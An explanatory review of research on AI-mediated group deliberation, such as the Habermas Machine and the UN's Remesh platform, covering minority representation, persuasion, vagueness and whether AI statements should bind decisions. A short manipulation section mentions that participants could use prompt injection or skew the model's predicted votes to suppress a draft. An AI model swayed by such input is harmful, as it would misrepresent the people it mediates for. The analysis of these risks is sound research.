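Tessler and colleagues measured minorities' influence with a program that places a text on a line between agreeing and disagreeing with a position. If the majority's opinions average 1 on this line and the minority's average 0, a statement at 0.71 gives the minority a weight of 0.29. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and the first statements gave them a weight of 0.29. Statements revised after critiques gave them 0.36. The researchers suggest that the first statement appeals to the majority, which prompts the minority to object, and the revision then moves towards the minority.

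Giving the minority extra weight makes sense if the aim is a text that everyone can accept. But if the statement is meant to report opinion, the extra weight would make readers think the minority was larger than it is. The measure also covers only one dimension, so the statement could leave out someone's idea of lowering the voting age only for local elections and still get the same score.

The discussions left groups less divided. The researchers scored each group by subtracting the percentage of members on the smaller side from the percentage on the larger side, so a 3–2 split scores 20 points and a 4–1 split scores 60. The score rose by about 8 points on average, equivalent to one in every five groups moving from a 3–2 split to a 4–1 split. In the first of the three rounds, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%.

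Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions but saw no group statement, and their groups became no less divided. That suggests the group statement had an effect beyond exposing people to other views. The AI may not have been essential, since views within groups converged similarly when a human mediator's statement won.

### A representative sample

The researchers repeated the procedure with 200 people who matched the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. The participants met online for three one-hour sessions in spring 2023 and discussed nine questions. The researchers called this a virtual citizens' assembly, although it had no expert speakers. Endorsement was as high as before, and groups again became less divided. On five of the nine questions, opinion shifted in a similar direction across groups.

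| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence for the last three shifts was weaker, and views on Brexit didn't change at all.

If the AI had a political slant, it might have pushed every group the same way. Tessler and colleagues found no clear relationship between which way a group's statements leaned and which way its members' opinions moved. The estimate was slightly positive, so a small influence is still possible. They measured opinions straight after the discussions, so the shifts may have faded later, as many did after the Dallas deliberative poll.

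### Approving, wanting and being persuaded

People can give a group statement the same rating for different reasons. Suppose someone writes that the voting age should stay at 18, and later endorses a statement that calls for better civics lessons and a review of the voting age in five years. They may find the statement acceptable but not what they would have chosen, they may have wanted it all along without thinking to write it, or the process may have persuaded them.

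The 56% preference for the AI's statements measures approval, as do the ratings in the abortion pilot. The pilot's raters had taken no part in producing the slate, so they had no effort of their own to justify. But their ratings can't show whether the raters already held a position or found it appealing when they read it. The fall in division in the UK groups is evidence of persuasion, because the study compared people's views before and after and had a control group.

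Evidence that people wanted something beforehand is harder to get, but the UK surveys contain some. After each discussion, members said whether their view had changed, and whether the final group statement or their own original text better expressed what they now thought. They reported no change in 60% of cases and chose the group statement in 67%. The two percentages add up to 127%, so in at least 27% of cases members reported no change and still preferred the group statement to their own text. In those cases, the group statement may have been a better expression of a view they already held.

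The choice blindness experiments suggest that people are poor judges of whether they have changed their minds. A stricter test would be to ask people, before the discussion, to choose between several concrete policies, including the one the group statement later recommends. That works only if the researchers can predict the recommendation. Otherwise, they could ask independent readers whether each person's original text already implied it.

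### Vague wording

Maximising endorsement rewards a system for avoiding anything divisive. One statement on the abortion slate says that abortion should be legal when the mother's life is in danger and, early in pregnancy, after rape or incest. It also calls for better education but doesn't say what the law should be in other cases, so people who favour quite different policies could all approve of it.

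The UK panel rated the AI's statements as more informative than the human mediators', which is some reassurance about vagueness. But the groups had only about five people, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 paper that larger groups might get short, bland statements. Researchers could test for vagueness by asking everyone who endorses a statement what it implies for a particular case, such as an abortion at ten weeks, and seeing how much their answers differ.

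One proposal is to handle large groups in stages. A thousand people could form 100 tables of ten, each with its own statement. The system would then look for agreement among ten tables at a time, and finally among the ten resulting statements. People could check the statement at every stage, which is much easier than checking a summary of 1,000 opinions. But small minorities' views could disappear early. If one person in ten holds a view, a typical table has one such person, and if most tables leave that view out of their statements, it may never reach the later stages.

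Some critics object to agreement as a goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, a 2026 paper, reports Volpe's argument that Habermas himself didn't think deliberation should be organised around reaching consensus. The system's designers reply that a group statement can describe a disagreement, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of the discussion without sharing every view in it. This defence is reasonable, but we can learn little from such an endorsement about which policy the person wants.

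### People whom the model understands less well

Proxy predictions may be less accurate for some people than for others. Tessler and colleagues mention people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words. If the model misinterprets their views, the simulated election miscounts their votes. The researchers propose showing people the model's predictions so they can correct mistakes. The system could also ask someone a follow-up question when its prediction for them is uncertain. Average accuracy, such as the 86.7% in the abortion pilot, doesn't show differences between groups, so researchers need to report accuracy for each group separately.

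In an audit of direct AI summaries, every model tested represented people who thought their view was in the minority less well than everyone else. For the audit, reported in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers collected 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. Some difference is expected, because a short summary that reflects how common each view is will give rare views less space. But according to *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026), a summary can also depend on the order in which the model reads the opinions, which should make no difference.

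These results show that a chatbot summarising a thousand comments may not treat minorities proportionally. Tessler and colleagues found that the Habermas Machine does, but they measured this in small groups and with a different method, so the findings don't contradict each other.

### What people lose by not talking

Henrik Skaug Sætra, a researcher in the ethics of technology, argues in *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM) that people who interact only with a machine aren't deliberating. Arguing face to face can build trust and help people understand what others value, and the UK experiments didn't measure whether participants came to respect those they disagreed with. Sætra also worries that people may examine an AI-written statement less critically because they think machines are neutral.

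Tessler and colleagues accept that their method gives up much of what people gain from meeting, but note that people may be more honest in private, when nobody can judge them for their opinions. They think relationships matter more in settling a conflict than in agreeing on a document, but that it is not yet known whether people will stand by an agreement reached without those relationships. Researchers could test this by assigning some groups to meet in person and others to use the system, then checking months later whether members still support the statement and how they feel about one another.

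A group statement can also leave out people's reasons for supporting it. Two people may support a higher minimum wage, one to reduce poverty and the other to reduce spending on benefits. They could endorse the same sentence and then disagree about how high the wage should be. Their different reasons would probably come up in a conversation, but here they come up only if someone mentions them in a critique.

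### Manipulation

Participants could exaggerate their opinions or use prompt injection. Using rankings instead of ratings limits the benefit of exaggeration, and in the Habermas Machine, members cast real votes after a simulated election based on the model's predictions of their votes. But they vote only on the drafts that the simulated election selected, so someone who can influence the predictions can keep a popular draft from reaching the vote, and the members wouldn't know it had existed.

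Whoever runs the system has more power than any participant, since they choose the question, the model and the voting rule. Technology companies have paid for much of this research. OpenAI partly funded the work on generative social choice through a 2023 programme that supported ten teams designing ways for the public to influence AI. In *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, Moats and Ganguly (2025) interviewed some of these teams and found that they shared several largely unspoken assumptions. Moats and Ganguly encourage other forms of participation, perhaps starting outside the technology industry.

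### Use outside experiments

*AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) describes the United Nations' use of an online platform called Remesh in peacebuilding. Participants write opinions and vote on some of each other's, and software predicts how they would vote on the rest, with a reported accuracy of 75% to 80%. In a version that Remesh presented in November 2024, the software also selects opinions with support across demographic groups, and a language model turns them into short statements. Experts review the statements, and participants vote on them. Earlier UN projects may not have included AI-written statements.

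Selecting for support across groups can favor an opinion that most people in each group don't support. Revel and Pénigaud imagine one opinion supported by 80% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans, and another supported by 30% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans. The second counts as better common ground because its lower level of support is 30%, compared with 10% for the first.

Participants' time limits how far these systems can grow. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI speeds up the mediator's work, but people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This would save participants a lot of effort, but it would remove the critiques and real votes that now correct the model's mistakes, so the result would depend entirely on the representatives' predictions of what people want. Given the weak results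 for digital twins, using such representatives seems premature for anything important.

### Discovery or decision

Revel and Pénigaud argue that AI-written statements can help people discover what they have in common, but should not be used to make binding decisions. They compare the statements to a compass, which helps travellers find a direction without fixing their route.

Their main reason is that a group has no single will for a machine to find. Different voting rules can produce different winners from the same rankings, as happened with the Brexit assembly's trade options, and people may answer differently in public and in private. Every method therefore gives one reasonable picture of opinion among several. They also think democracy needs a gap between the people and anyone who claims to speak for them. If a government could say that a machine had established what the public wants,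 it could dismiss its opponents as disagreeing with the public.

They draw on Habermas's distinction between informal public debate, where people raise problems and work out what they think, and institutions such as parliaments, which make decisions and have to justify them. AI-written statements would belong to the informal debate. A vague or biased statement does less harm there, because people can criticise it and write another.

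Election results are also binding and can also depend on the voting rule, but voters can see how an election works, recount the ballots and vote the winner out. Nobody can recount a model's predictions by hand, and the people whose votes it predicted may not know that it got them wrong.

Revel and Pénigaud would like to drop predicted ratings and have a model summarise people's considered opinions directly, if that proves reliable. The abortion pilot gives this idea some support, since the direct slate did almost as well. But the simulated election was the most valuable part of the Habermas Machine, and direct summaries represented minorities worse in the 2025 audit.

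A government that wanted to act on an AI-written statement could put it to a public vote, as British Columbia did with its assembly's proposal. The model would add an option to the ballot, and voters would decide whether to adopt it.
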